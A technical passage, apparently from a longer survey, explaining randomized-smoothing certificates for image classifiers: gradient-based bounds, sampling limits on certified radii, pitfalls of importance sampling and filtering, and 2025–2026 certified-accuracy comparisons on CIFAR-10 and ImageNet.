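The smoothed vote share p(x) is a smooth function of the input even when the base classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so it has a gradient. Levine and colleagues asked how much the gradient's length could improve the certificate. For a half-space, that length is

φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ,

where φ is the standard normal density, and no failure set with the same p can have a larger one. A smaller gradient therefore proves that the failure set isn't a half-space, and the certified radius can grow.

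They worked out the new worst case exactly. The correct region becomes a slab between two parallel planes, with failures on both sides. If the gradient is zero, each side has half the failure probability, and the radius is slightly less than the standard certificate would give for half the failure rate. At p = 0.6 the radius rises from 0.25σ to slightly less than 0.84σ, but at p = 0.99 it rises only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ.

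For the centred ball, this raises the certified radius only from 0.233 to 0.258, while the true distance is 1.36. The gain is small even though the gradient is zero by symmetry, which is the most favourable value possible. A zero gradient doesn't prove that the failures surround the image evenly, because two failure regions on opposite sides can also produce one.

Levine and colleagues call the modest gain a "fundamental negative result". A base classifier exists that attains their bound, so improving on it would require more information about the classifier than the vote share and the gradient's length.

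The gradient is also hard to measure. The estimator of Levine and colleagues requires a number of noisy copies that grows in proportion to d. They therefore designed a variant of smoothing for which the number of samples required doesn't depend explicitly on d, and it marginally improved the certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, independently found the same certificate, with an estimator that needs a number of samples growing only as √d. With gradient information, the certified region extends farther in directions where the vote share rises, so it is no longer a ball. The gains were small for ordinary Euclidean attacks, which can use the worst direction, but larger for attacks limited to one colour channel.

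They prove that the higher derivatives could in principle close the gap completely. Gaussian smoothing makes the vote share so regular that all its derivatives at a single image determine its value everywhere. A certificate that used them all would give the exact region in which the correct label keeps more than half the votes. The gap therefore comes from how little the standard certificate measures, not from the smoothed classifier itself. Such a certificate isn't practical, since estimating even the first derivative takes a great many samples.

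### The sampling ceiling

No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in two steps. They first classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top label. Then they classify 100,000 fresh copies, count how often that label appears, and calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. They need fresh copies because the label was chosen for being the most frequent among the first 100, so reusing those would bias the estimate upward. If the lower bound is above one half, they use it in the radius formula. Otherwise they certify nothing. The chance of certifying a false radius for an image is at most 0.1%.

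In the running example, this uncertainty reduces the radius only slightly. A true failure rate of 0.14% produces about 140 failures in 100,000 draws, and the lower bound on p then gives a radius of 0.291 instead of 0.299.

The loss is much greater when failures are too rare to observe. If all n draws are correct, the best lower bound on p is α^(1/n), where α is the allowed chance of error. The largest radius that anyone can certify in this way is therefore

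σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For α = 0.001 this gives the following limits.

| Draws, all correct | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |
| 24 million | 5.00σ |

Cohen and colleagues round the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify up to 4σ, but certifying 4σ would take about 218,000 draws. This limit applies even if the base classifier never fails. For the flat-ended tube with σ = 0.1, the true probability would justify a radius of about 0.8, but 100,000 draws can certify only 0.38.

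The two-label formula requires a confidence bound for every class. The usual safe method divides α equally among the classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this lowers the limit from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues reduce this loss by grouping the unlikely classes and dividing α among a few groups.

Taking more draws is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) gives the total for 50,000 images as more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares directly, with a calibration step that turns the predictions into radii. Guarantees from this kind of calibration normally hold on average over images, not separately for each one.

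### Why draws around an attack are not enough

With importance sampling, a few hundred draws around the nearest failure can measure a rate of one in a million. This doesn't raise the ceiling, because a certificate needs an upper limit on the total failure probability, including failures that nobody has found.

Suppose an attack finds a flat piece of the boundary at a distance of 4.75σ and misses another at 3σ in the opposite direction. Draws around the attack's point give a failure rate of about one in a million, which would imply a radius of 4.75σ. That radius is too large, because the smoothed classifier changes its label at 3σ. As in the earlier example with ten flat pieces, the shifted draws don't reveal what they miss, whereas 100,000 ordinary draws would produce about 135 failures.

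Ordinary draws allow a strict bound because each one counts as either zero or one, whatever the shape of the failure set. Importance weights have no such limit, so a single unseen draw could outweigh all the others. Mixing in some ordinary draws limits the weights, but failures that the shifted draws cannot reach still face the same ceiling as before, with fewer ordinary draws to find them. For a similar reason, Cohen and colleagues decided against the splitting method of Webb and colleagues for estimating rare failure rates, which appeared to lack a formal guarantee at a stated confidence.

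Discarding some of the noisy copies can also produce false certificates. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that keep only the copies on which the base classifier is confident. If a system keeps 10% of the copies and 90% of those get the same label, the system reports a vote share of 90%. But only 9% of all the copies are both kept and given that label, and the proof applies to the 9% figure.

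Khilji and colleagues' simplest counterexample has one input variable and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy inputs below −1, which get one label, and those above 1, which get the other. At an input of −0.1, the leading label has 57.6% of the kept votes, and the standard formula gives a radius of 0.19. That radius is too large, because the label changes at zero, only 0.1 away. The two-label formula gives exactly 0.1 if it uses the probability, for each label, that a noisy input is kept and gets that label. They also found false radii of this kind in a published filtering system. They prove that applying the standard formula to the kept votes is safe if the region of kept inputs is convex. The region in this example is not convex, because it consists of two separate intervals.

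### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0.

Most later progress has come from better base classifiers, since the formula already gave the largest radius that can be certified from the vote share. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones classifies noisy ones poorly. Several newer systems first remove the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network that image generators use, and then classify the result.

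The noise level sets a trade-off. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for one such system at three noise levels, with 10,000 draws per image.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

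The zeros occur because the number of noise samples limits the radius that can be certified. With 10,000 samples and σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.80, and more than a third are still certified at 0.75. Stronger noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

Sun and colleagues choose σ separately for each image instead of using one compromise value for all of them. This choice has to be robust, or an attacker could change the noise level instead of the label, so they use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify a radius for that choice as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two chances of error add up. The theorems are verified in the proof-checking language Lean. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

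*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to recognise noisy images without a separate cleaning step. Its largest model takes 1 minute 41 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 draws. The table gives this model's results on 500 ImageNet images, together with those of Sun and colleagues and of *LipNeXt*, which doesn't use noise.

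| Method on ImageNet | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, largest model | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Diffusion model and classifier, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| *LipNeXt*, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | – | – |

At radii of 0.5 and 1.0, the results for the model of Lei and colleagues and the diffusion system are too close to separate, since 500 images leave a standard error of about two percentage points. Lei and colleagues report a clear advantage over diffusion systems, but the one they compared against had a smaller classifier than the system in the table. Their row also combines results from networks tuned separately for noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Networks tuned for the two lower levels cannot certify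 a radius of 2.0, and the results at smaller radii almost certainly come from networks tuned for less noise, so no single classifier achieves the whole row.

Choosing σ per image doesn't certify the most images at any of the radii shown. A fixed σ of 0.5 certifies more up to a radius of 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 certifies 24.0% at a radius of 2.0. The advantage of choosing σ per image is that a single system certifies a useful share of images across the whole range. The improvements that Sun and colleagues emphasise, such as 17.1% at a radius of 1.0, are relative gains over an earlier method that also adapts the noise.

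In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network whose output cannot change more than its input does. The top score's lead over the second-highest therefore sets a minimum distance to any failure. This certificate applies to the network itself, holds with certainty and needs no sampling. However, the restriction greatly reduces accuracy on ImageNet, where certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 is 22.4%, compared with more than 50% for smoothing.

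The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10. A *LipNeXt* network with 512 million parameters, trained with extra images from a diffusion model, certifies 81.7% of images at a radius of 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. The smoothed model of Lei and colleagues certifies 73.4% at 0.25, 61.4% at 0.5, 48.0% at 0.75 and 39.2% at 1.0. Smoothing does better at the larger radii, since it certifies more images at 0.5 than *LipNeXt* does at 0.42.

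These radii are small compared with the perturbations in attacks that change every pixel slightly. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 of 255 brightness levels. A perturbation of the same length spread evenly over a whole ImageNet image changes each value by less than one level. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a length of about 12, nearly five times the largest radius for which Lei and colleagues report results, 2.5, where their model certifies 25% of images.
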